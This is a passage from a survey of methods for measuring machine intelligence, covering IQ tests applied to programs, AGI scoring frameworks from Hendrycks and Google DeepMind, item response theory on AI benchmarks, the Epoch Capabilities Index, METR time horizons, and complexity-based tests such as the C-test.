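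These allowances don't weaken Sanghi and Dowe's argument, though they would matter if the claim were that the program deserved its 96. As Hernández-Orallo reports the argument, the program can pass IQ tests but is not intelligent, so passing them doesn't show that a machine is intelligent. More programming would only have strengthened the argument, because the program was a big switch.

It is less clear whether the program met Detterman's challenge. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argued in 2012 that it came close to the higher level, since it passed some tests it had not seen before. But those tests contained familiar types of question, and Sanghi and Dowe conceded that the program would fail a non-standard test. In his 2016 survey, Hernández-Orallo placed it on the lower level.

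It also does not contradict Bringsjord and Schimanski's definition, which requires solid performance on all validated tests, because this program managed only some of them. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid discuss whether human intelligence tests can measure machines. They suggest that one possible reason people disagree so sharply is that some have a broader range of tests in mind than others.

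### Why a test can lose its meaning

A test is *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists check this on people. They find, for example, that people who are good at continuing number series tend to be good at many other things, so a short test of number series is informative about a person's wider abilities. Sanghi and Dowe's program can get the same score just because someone programmed in the common types of series, so its score is not evidence of wider abilities.

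Dowe and Hernández-Orallo trace the problem to the lack of a reference population. An IQ of 110 is meaningful because it compares a person with other people. Psychologists also estimate how hard a question is from the share of people who get it right. There is no comparable population of machines, and an "average machine" makes no sense when anyone can write a program that fails the easy questions and gets the hard ones right.

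The relationship between test performance and general intelligence (*g*) in people also does not hold for computers. Series completion is strongly related to *g* in people, but simple programs can do it. Reading distorted letters probably has almost no relation to *g*, because people do it without thinking. Computers in 2012 could not do it, so websites used it in CAPTCHAs to distinguish human visitors from bots.

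Dowe and Hernández-Orallo expected Detterman's battery to change as CAPTCHAs have. Once programs passed some of the tests, the board would be tempted to replace them with ones that machines still failed. After a few rounds, the battery would consist of whatever was difficult for current technology, and would have no particular connection with intelligence. They still thought that some human IQ tests were much better than anything AI researchers had developed, and certainly better than chess or *Jeopardy!*, but they objected to treating these tests as the final standard.

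Psychologists who test animals face a milder version of the problem. A dolphin can't read instructions, so experimenters use rewards, and they need different equipment for a dolphin and an ape even if the test is otherwise the same. Hernández-Orallo considered using animal tests for machines. These tests don't rely on language, but many of their memory tasks would be too easy for a computer, and finding its way around the real world would be too hard.

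Wang and colleagues advise against assuming that human tests work for language models just because the models learn from human writing. People's answers to a personality questionnaire stay much the same if the questions come in reverse order, while a language model's answers can change substantially. Such a test isn't *reliable* for the model, meaning that it doesn't give consistent results, and an unreliable test can't be valid.

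Wang and colleagues also expect the list of abilities to differ between people and AI systems. Processing speed is a sign of intelligence in people, but small language models usually run faster than large ones without being more intelligent. Making things up without noticing is a common fault of AI systems but a rare neurological symptom in people, so there is little reason to test healthy adults for it. They therefore propose borrowing the methods of psychological testing but leave open which human tests to keep. Researchers would first identify the constructs that explain AI performance, then design tests for them, and then check that the tests are reliable and valid for AI systems.

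### From single tasks to general abilities

Another reply is to define abilities without reference to a human population. In Hernández-Orallo's universal psychometrics, an ability is a property defined over a class of tasks, and tasks and abilities differ only in degree. Sorting one office's mail is a narrow class, sorting mail in any language is wider, and sorting documents of any kind is wider still. Merging two classes gives a more general class and so a more general ability. The most general ability, general intelligence, covers every possible cognitive task.

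This makes the planning competition easier to place, since it can fall between the two extremes. The formula for an average task score also still applies, with M standing for a class of tasks that represents the ability. But someone has to choose the tasks and their weights, and an evaluator who defines reasoning by logic puzzles will rank systems differently from one who defines it by legal arguments.

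The continuum also weakens the original argument that abilities *explain* performance across tasks. If spatial ability is just performance on the class of spatial tasks, it can't explain why a system does well on them. The concept is useful only if results on some of the tasks predict results on others that the evaluator left out. Whichever view of abilities one takes, the evidence that counts is successful prediction on new tasks, and neither of the two best-known recent frameworks has yet provided it.

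### A score for general intelligence

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable they start from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, and McGrew, one of its leading theorists, is a co-author. They derive ten components from the broad abilities and give each of them 10% of the total. Their grades for two OpenAI models were as follows:

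| Component | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to writing essays | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
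| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple cognitive tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

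Each component has smaller parts with their own pass marks. In science, for example, a model gets 1% if it is proficient in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and 2% if it is proficient in at least two. The usual evidence is the top mark on an Advanced Placement exam, which American students take at the end of high school. The grader must also check that the model hasn't memorized the answers.

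One of the reasoning problems is to plan a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, using only the available direct flights and reaching Bucharest in time to meet a friend between days 10 and 14. (Reykjavik, then London, then Bucharest works if each travel day counts for both cities.) The model gets the problem as ordinary text, and nobody switches on a planning program for it, which partly answers Hernández-Orallo's complaint about the planning competition.

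Hendrycks and colleagues specified tasks, gave examples, and left graders free to use the best tests available at the time, rather than publishing a fixed benchmark. This protects the framework against models that have trained on the test questions, but two graders can give the same model different scores, as the authors accept.

The scores for each ability are more informative than the total. GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4. Ten of these came from images and sound, which GPT-4 could not handle at all in this assessment, and another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, where the tests include asking about the main conflict in a film that the user showed the model last weekend.

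Hendrycks and colleagues also describe what they call *capability contortions*, in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. A model that can't store anything new may reread a whole set of documents for every request, and one that recalls facts unreliably may look them up online. On ordinary tasks, these workarounds can be mistaken for the missing ability, a problem that seldom arises on this scale when testing people.

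A weighted average also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. *A Definition of AGI* notes that a system could score 90% overall with nothing for memory storage and still be "functionally impaired", and it recommends reporting the whole profile. If systems were scored by their weakest ability instead, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, and the scores would show no progress over the two years between them. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which cites the framework, proposes an alternative measure.

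The division into ten components also affects the total. McGrew's table of 16 abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one, while the framework counts them as two, so together they make up 20% of the total. Merging them and weighting the resulting nine components equally would raise both scores slightly, GPT-5's to about 61% and GPT-4's to about 28%. GPT-5 stays ahead under any sensible weights, since it scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every component. The remaining distance to 100% depends much more on the choice of components and weights.

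*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to judge claims about AGI, rates the approach highly because it draws on a century of test construction and specifies precisely whom machines are compared with. It gives only partial credit for the stability of the standard. Human psychology fixes the list of domains, but whoever applies the standard decides how to adapt the tests, weight the domains and combine the results. Speed is an example of why adaptation matters. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total score, the same as reasoning, and their tests include simple reaction time, although Wang and colleagues had doubted two years earlier that speed indicates intelligence in machines.

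Few results are available to weigh against these criticisms. In August 2026 the framework's official page still had scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, used the published 2025 scores. The 57% score describes a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so it should not be used to estimate how far AI is from the framework's standard today.

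Hendrycks and colleagues took their model of abilities from psychology, citing Carroll. They don't cite Hernández-Orallo's survey or Bringsjord and Schimanski, but they do cite a 2007 survey of machine intelligence tests by Legg and Hutter and a 2024 paper by Gignac and Szodorai that discusses both human psychometrics and AI testing. These citations link their framework indirectly to the early work, so they can't be counted as having developed the idea independently.

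### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) objected that existing efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their framework has ten *faculties*. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

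Both frameworks happen to have ten parts, but the contents differ. DeepMind's list draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychology. Hendrycks and colleagues treat understanding other people's beliefs as a part of reasoning worth 2%, while DeepMind places it in a separate faculty of social cognition. DeepMind's framework has no separate faculty for mathematics. It also leaves out speed, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, and recommends measuring it separately across all the faculties.

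The proposed evaluation has three stages:

1. Evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have trained on them, and an independent party should check them. They should also vary in difficulty and format.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
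3. For each faculty, evaluators calculate what share of the people the system outperforms, which gives a profile of ten percentages.

The human sample supplies the reference population that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo found missing, though it consists only of people. Comparing a system with this sample can show that the system solves more reasoning problems than 62% of adults, but not that the problems measure reasoning in the system. Burnell and colleagues list this kind of invalidity as a source of uncertainty, along with badly written tasks and AI systems giving different answers on different runs. Their protocol has no separate stage for testing validity, whereas the one Wang and colleagues proposed does.

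A system above the human median on all ten faculties could outscore far fewer than half of people on all ten at once, because someone who is poor at one thing may be good at another. Burnell and colleagues write that such a system matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample, but this is true only of each faculty taken separately. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only about one person in 1,000 would fall below the median on every one. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real figure would be higher, but still less than half.

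Tools also make abilities harder to measure. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because users meet it in that form and outsiders often can't separate the parts. But if a system can search the internet, a history question no longer tests its memory. They require at a minimum that the people in the comparison get the same tools, which makes the comparison fair but still doesn't test the system's memory. Hendrycks and colleagues instead turn search off for common-sense questions and allow it for questions about current affairs.

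The DeepMind paper contains no scores for real systems, only three illustrated profiles of hypothetical ones, because tests don't exist for much of its list of faculties. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five least-covered faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed on April 16, 2026, with results due on June 1.

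The DeepMind paper has closer links to the early work than the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues does. Burnell and colleagues thank Hernández-Orallo for feedback and cite two papers he co-wrote, though not his survey arguing for ability-oriented evaluation. Legg, who proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence with Hutter in 2007, is a co-author of the DeepMind paper.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to establish how a weakness in one faculty affects a system's real-world work. They expect on theoretical grounds that a system that can't plan will struggle with long projects, but they call for experiments to confirm this and insist that anyone who deploys a system also test it on the actual job. They leave open how to combine many task results into one score per faculty. Adding the results up is the simplest method, but they suggest item response theory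 could be more robust, citing one of the two papers by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues.

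## Putting difficulty and ability on one scale

Adding up the results of many tasks gives a system as much credit for an easy problem as for a hard one. *Item response theory* (IRT), which Burnell and colleagues mentioned as a possible replacement, puts the difficulty of problems and the ability of test-takers on the same scale. Educational psychologists developed its vocabulary, in which a question is an *item* and a test-taker is a *respondent*. In the 2010s, Hernández-Orallo and others applied IRT to AI by treating problems as items and AI systems as respondents.

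### The curve for one question

The three-parameter version of the theory describes each question by a curve:

p(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the respondent's ability and p(θ) is the probability of a right answer. The question's *difficulty*, b, sets where the curve sits on the ability scale. The *discrimination*, a, sets how steeply the curve rises there. The *guessing* parameter, c, is the chance that a respondent with very low ability gets the question right.

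For a question with a = 1.5, b = 3 and c = 0.1, a respondent with ability 0 has an exponent of 4.5, and e^4.5 is about 90. The fraction is 0.9/91, or about 0.01, so the probability is about 0.11, nearly all of it from lucky guessing. At ability 3 the exponent is 0 and the fraction is 0.9/2, so the probability is 0.55. At ability 4 it is about 0.84. Going from ability 3 to 4 therefore raises the probability by 29 percentage points, while going from 0 to 1 raises it by only about 3.

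Ability and difficulty share a scale in the sense that a respondent whose ability equals a question's difficulty would have a 50% chance of answering it correctly if c were 0.

Lowering a to 0.3 flattens the curve. The chance of a right answer then rises only from 0.36 at ability 0 to 0.62 at ability 4, so one answer reveals little about the respondent's ability. A negative a makes the curve fall, so stronger respondents get the question wrong more often than weaker ones. On an exam, the likely cause is a badly worded question or a mistake in the answer key.

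Birnbaum's 1968 method needs only a table of right and wrong answers. It starts with rough ability estimates, such as the number of questions each person got right, and finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the answers. It then treats those values as known and re-estimates the abilities, repeating both steps until the estimates stabilize.

The answers can't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. Examiners have to choose a zero and a unit, much as the makers of thermometers did.

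### Different tests, same scale

The method separates a test's difficulty from the ability of the people who took it, so it can compare groups that sat different tests, as long as something links them, such as shared questions. Suppose two classes take different exams that have ten questions in common. For simplicity, assume that everyone in a class has the same ability, that a is 1 and that there is no guessing. On the shared questions, the first class gets 50% right and the second gets 73%. A score of 50% means that ability equals the questions' difficulty, and 73% means that ability is one unit higher, so the second class is one unit more able.

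Now suppose that each class gets 50% right on the rest of its own exam. The second class is one unit more able, so the questions that only it answered must be one unit harder, even though the scores are equal. People who sat both exams could provide the same link without any shared questions. Without shared questions or people, the examiner can't tell a weak class with an easy exam from a strong class with a hard one.

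Known difficulties also make *adaptive testing* possible. A computer asks a question of medium difficulty, uses the answer to update its estimate of the respondent's ability, and picks a next question whose difficulty is close to that estimate. It repeats this until the estimate is precise enough. In the worked example with a difficulty of 3, respondents with abilities of −1 and 0 have chances of 0.10 and 0.11 of answering correctly, so the question barely distinguishes between them. An adaptive test would give them easier questions, and their results would still be comparable with everyone else's.

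In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) recommended that, as a first step, organizers of AI competitions publish the estimated difficulty of each problem and use those estimates to score new entrants in later editions. Organizers would re-estimate difficulty only when the field of entrants had changed a good deal.

### Difficulty from respondents and from problems

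That re-estimation is necessary because IRT infers difficulty from a population. A question counts as hard if few people answer it correctly and those who do have high ability. If the people change, so do the difficulty and the estimated abilities of everyone who took the test. It is natural for a chess rating to depend on the other players, but, as Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo pointed out, it is stranger for a program's estimated ability in a single-player video game to shift because somebody added a different program to the comparison.

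The alternative is to derive difficulty from the problem itself, for example from the length of the shortest program that solves it. This difficulty would be the same whoever took the test. But Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo saw no useful formula for video games. The number of enemies or the size of the playing area would be a poor measure of how hard a game is, and the theoretical definitions would take too much computation.

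In *When AI Difficulty Is Easy*, Martínez-Plumed, Falcón and colleagues (2022) tried an approach between the two, training standard regression models to predict a problem's IRT difficulty. An evaluator could then rate a new problem before any system had attempted it, though the ratings would still reflect any peculiarities of the original population of systems.

### Classifiers and mislabeled examples

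The first large trial in machine learning used *classifiers*, programs that sort examples into categories, as the spam filter does. In *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues (2016) tested 128 classifiers from 15 families of methods, treating every example in a dataset as a question. They added seven artificial classifiers as reference points. Three guessed at random, one always chose the most common category, one always chose the rarest, one was always right and one was always wrong.

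Their demonstration dataset, Cassini, had 200 points in three categories, and they had deliberately made 10% of them noisy. The curve rose with ability, as it should, for 180 points and fell for the other 20, which were exactly the noisy ones. Fitting the IRT model had therefore identified the bad labels without anyone marking them in advance. The curve fell for these points because strong classifiers had learned the real pattern, so their answers didn't match the bad labels, while weak classifiers' answers sometimes did.

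The same points distorted the ability estimates. Many ordinary classifiers were rated more able than the perfect one, which gives the "right" answer on the 20 bad points, where a right answer lowers the ability estimate. When Martínez-Plumed and colleagues deleted the points with falling curves, the perfect classifier ranked highest and the always-wrong one lowest.

Educational testers commonly delete such points, but doing so is riskier here. A second dataset covered 270 heart patients and had no added noise. Its falling curves mostly belonged to patients who resembled the opposite group. Some may have been mislabeled and others may have been unusual, and a hospital would want to keep the unusual ones in its test. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues left the question open.

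The guessing parameter, c, also no longer measured the chance of a correct guess, which is about 0.25 on a four-option exam question. The Cassini categories occur in proportions of 40%, 40% and 20%, so a random classifier that respects those proportions is right 36% of the time (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²). But the estimated c for four sample points ranged from almost 0 to 0.71, so it had become an extra parameter that helped the curve fit.

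The trial did show a weakness that average accuracy hides. On the heart data, a nearest-neighbor method, which gives each patient the same label as the most similar known patients, had an overall accuracy of 93%. It was the best of nine classifiers on the easy and medium cases but the second worst on the hardest sixth.

### Video games that stronger programs fail

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo's 2018 paper applied the method to whole games. They collected published results for about 40 learning methods on 49 Atari games, and counted a method as successful on a game if it did at least as well as a human player. No method succeeded on seven of the games, including *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and every method succeeded on one. IRT can't place a question that everyone gets right or everyone gets wrong, so these eight games were excluded. This is a problem for measuring progress,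 because the next advances would show on the seven unbeaten games.

They also analyzed the 2015 General Video Game AI competition, in which 23 programs made 28,175 attempts at games they had not seen before.

| Trial | Systems | Problems analyzed | Problems that stronger systems failed more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassini points | 128 classifiers | 200 | 20 |
| Atari games | About 40 learning methods | 41 | 4 |
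| General Video Game AI | 23 programs | 154 game versions | 6 |

Tennis, one of the four odd Atari games, had the highest estimated difficulty of all, 8.22, and a discrimination of −0.13. The likely reason is that a program can avoid losing points by never serving, so a crude strategy beats a half-developed serious one. The negative discrimination suggests that Tennis is a poor test, even though its difficulty alone would make it look like the most demanding game in the collection.

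Some of the other estimates are hard to take literally. Difficulties in the competition ran from −29.58 to 84.53, on a scale where most abilities lie within a few units of zero. Such extreme values tend to appear when a curve is nearly flat and the point of even odds has to be extrapolated far beyond the data. Only 23 programs were available for estimating the 154 curves.

The abilities ranked the systems almost exactly as their average scores did. What the analysis added was mostly information about the games, plus a new measure of the systems, *generality*. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo compared two calculators. One multiplies only even numbers, and the other multiplies anything until the numbers get too long for it. Both fail on many problems, but the second fails only on the hard ones, and most people would call it general. Generality in their sense is the inverse of the spread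 in a system's results at each level of difficulty, summed over the levels:

γ = 1 / Σ σ(h)²

where σ(h) is the standard deviation of the system's results on problems of difficulty h. A system that solves everything up to some level and nothing beyond it has no spread at any level, so its generality is infinite.

The correlation between ability and generality was −0.16 for the Atari methods and −0.03 for the competition programs. Better systems were not noticeably more specialized, despite concerns that they would be. This evidence is modest because several of the Atari methods were variants of one algorithm.

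*Data vs classifiers, who wins?* describes a 2019 paper by the same group as the most complete account of applying IRT in machine learning. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025) continues this line of work, treating datasets as tests and classifiers as test takers. Other researchers also brought IRT to AI. The reading list *What is Item Response Theory?* includes a 2016 paper by Lalor, Wu and Yu that used IRT to build an evaluation scale for language processing.

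### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known descendant of these methods applies the formula to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to follow progress over periods longer than the life of any one test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

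where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the IRT curve with the guessing term removed. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

This scale also has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It illustrates the effect of slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

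Old and new benchmarks can be linked through models tested on both, just as the two classes were linked through their shared questions. Data that Epoch AI published in 2025 contain a chain of such links. LLaMA-7B, an early 2023 model, scored 11% on GSM8K, a set of simple math word problems. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder competition-style test. GPT-5 scored 87% on the OTIS test and 25% on FrontierMath. LLaMA-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common in this chain, but both can be placed on one scale, at 96 and 150.

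GPT-4 is a weak link in this chain because its scores of 92% and 1% are both on the flat parts of the curves, where a large change in capability barely changes the score. The index relies on many overlapping chains. At that point it used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

The newest benchmarks cause a related problem. Few models do well on them at first, so nearly all the data come from the bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

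Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. The record is 24 points above the score of GPT-5, which OpenAI released 15 months earlier. That is a gain of about 19 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

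The formula also shows why neither of Epoch's two example benchmarks would be much use for comparing models at this level. Models at 169 and 174 should score about 87% and 91% on WeirdML, and both should score above 99% on ARC-AGI.

Ho and colleagues cite the journal version of the 2018 Atari paper among five earlier attempts to apply IRT to AI benchmarks, which is just enough to count the index as having adopted the early idea. But they cite these attempts to contrast them with their own, and Epoch's methodology credits IRT to educational testing, which could have supplied the formula without any help from AI researchers.

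### What a single axis hides

The index assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, and Ho and colleagues say this isn't true. Suppose a coding benchmark and a vision benchmark have the same difficulty and slope. One model scores 80% on coding and 40% on vision, and another does the reverse. Both models get the same capability score, and the formula predicts roughly 60% for each model on each test, so all four predictions are off by about 20 percentage points.

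Real models deviate in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A separate analysis of nearly the same data, which Ho and colleagues describe, found that two dimensions account for most of the differences in scores. The first was close to the index. The second, which the analysis's author named "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

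How much this matters depends on the use. The single number explains on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. That seems good enough for charting overall progress among language models, but it isn't good enough for choosing a model to read medical images. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and explains that a model could have 160 in mathematics and 155 overall.

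The assumption would cause more problems if people were on the scale too. Most people find ARC-AGI's visual puzzles easy but score close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many language models have shown the opposite pattern. No single order of difficulty fits both groups. Multidimensional versions of IRT give each respondent several abilities and give each test a weight for each ability. They need much more data, because different sets of abilities can explain the same scores equally well.

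Because the index treats each whole benchmark as one item, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count twice, even though no model had answered any new questions. Ho and colleagues accepted this problem because only overall scores are published for many benchmarks.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection that would also apply to a scale with several axes. Claims that AI is speeding up or slowing down need a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. If a system could make scientific breakthroughs even occasionally, the step from never to occasionally would matter far more than any later rise in the success rate.

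Epoch describes its index as linear, and it is linear in the log odds of solving benchmark problems. Five extra points multiply the odds of success on ARC-AGI by about 2.9 wherever a model starts. But Lewis is right that usefulness need not rise at the same pace. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability began growing nearly twice as fast around April 2024, and that finding relies on linearity in the log odds. Their method also has a high rate of false alarms, reporting an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

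### Difficulty in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it, so the scale uses units people already understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's *50% time horizon* as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR first times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, most of them in software. Then it gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results:

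p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With h = 4 hours and β = 1, a model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon refers to human time, and the model itself could finish a four-hour task in minutes.

The curve is again the IRT curve, with the logarithm of h as ability and the logarithm of t as difficulty. The main change is that METR measures difficulty using people, so adding a new AI model doesn't change it. The paper shares no authors with the early AI studies. METR more likely took the curve from educational testing than from the Atari work, but logistic curves are so common in statistics that it may have taken it from neither.

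The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for a machine. Copying out 10,000 figures takes a person days and a computer almost no time, while a model may fail at a puzzle that a person solves at a glance. The scale works to the extent that, among the kind of tasks METR uses, those that take people longer are also harder for models.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A scale in hours can saturate like any other benchmark. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that the interval was so wide because the model had nearly exhausted the test, which had few very long tasks, and because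 METR had often estimated the human times for those tasks instead of measuring them.

METR's November 2026 update added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March Cotra thought that far too low, but the forecast was quite close, at least on the new tasks.

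Nine days after the update, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time barely changes because multiplying every human time by the same factor keeps the ratios between models' horizons the same. The error would not cancel out in this way if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

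Some forecasters convert one scale into the other. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When the index launched, Epoch noted that 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the horizon. By that rule, Fable 5.2's 24-point lead over GPT-5 would mean a horizon about 28 times as long. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such conversions with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal research work. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the conversion, since Epoch offered the rule only as a rough match at one moment. But real research work is also messier than a benchmark task, and the conversion alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 33.

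Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Measuring a time horizon requires counting successes and failures, so for work like this, scorers must first agree on what counts as a success.

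## Formal definitions of machine intelligence

METR rates a task by the time people need for it, and item response theory infers difficulty from the results of whoever took the test. Some researchers wanted a measure that didn't depend on any population, so they turned to the theory of computation, the mathematical study of what programs can do. They used the length of a program to measure how complex a problem is, and used that complexity to define intelligence.

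### Kolmogorov complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it with a loop. A string of zeros and ones that records a trillion coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because it is very unlikely that any program much shorter than the string itself can print it.

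Random strings are complex because there are too few short programs to produce them all. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits. A program is also a string of binary digits, and fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are shorter than n − 10 digits. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than 10 digits shorter than the string itself.

In symbols, the complexity of an object x is

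K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

Here p is a program, l(p) is its length in binary digits (bits), and U is the *reference machine*, an idealized computer that runs the programs. Choosing the machine is like choosing a programming language, since some languages express a given idea more briefly than others. But any such machine can simulate any other, given a translator program. If the translator is 500 bits long, switching machines adds at most 500 bits to the complexity of any object. That hardly matters for a string of a trillion digits, but it can outweigh the real differences between short objects, such as the questions on a test.

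Another drawback of K is that no program can calculate it for every object. Finding the shortest program requires trying the shorter candidates. Some of them never stop running, and no general method can tell those from the ones that are merely slow.

### The C-test

In an IQ test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next value is 58. People who answer 10 are applying *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, and Kolmogorov complexity gives "simplest" an exact meaning.

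Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado built the C-test on this idea in 1998. To get a quantity they could calculate, they replaced K with a variant by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, written Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A program that runs forever then has infinite complexity, so a search can safely abandon candidates that run too long. Three of the test's items are:

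| Complexity (Kt) | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The first series moves three letters forward each time. The second interleaves two series, one running backwards (a, z, y, x) and one skipping every other letter (a, c, e, g). In the third, the block b, d, b, c begins at the third letter and then repeats with each letter moved forward one place, so the block after c, e, c, d starts with d. Other items leave a gap in the middle of the series instead of at the end.

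Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado kept only items for which one explanation was clearly simpler than all the others, so the test has no equivalent of the answer 58. People did worse on the test as the calculated complexity of the items rose, and Legg and Hutter called the results "intuitively reasonable". Calculating difficulty in advance is an advantage over item response theory, which can't rate a question until somebody has tried it. However, the evidence covers only letter series, and the calculation takes a lot of computation. Legg and Veness report in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that finding the complexity of a program of 15 symbols took more than 2 trillion program runs.

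The C-test also has the same problem as IQ tests for machines. A program that only searched for short rules that fit a series could score very well on it, much like Sanghi and Dowe's IQ-test program. Legg and Hutter criticized the C-test for being passive, because it supplies all the information the test-taker needs and never requires them to act to find something out.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

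Legg and Hutter collected about 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then defined each part of the sentence mathematically.

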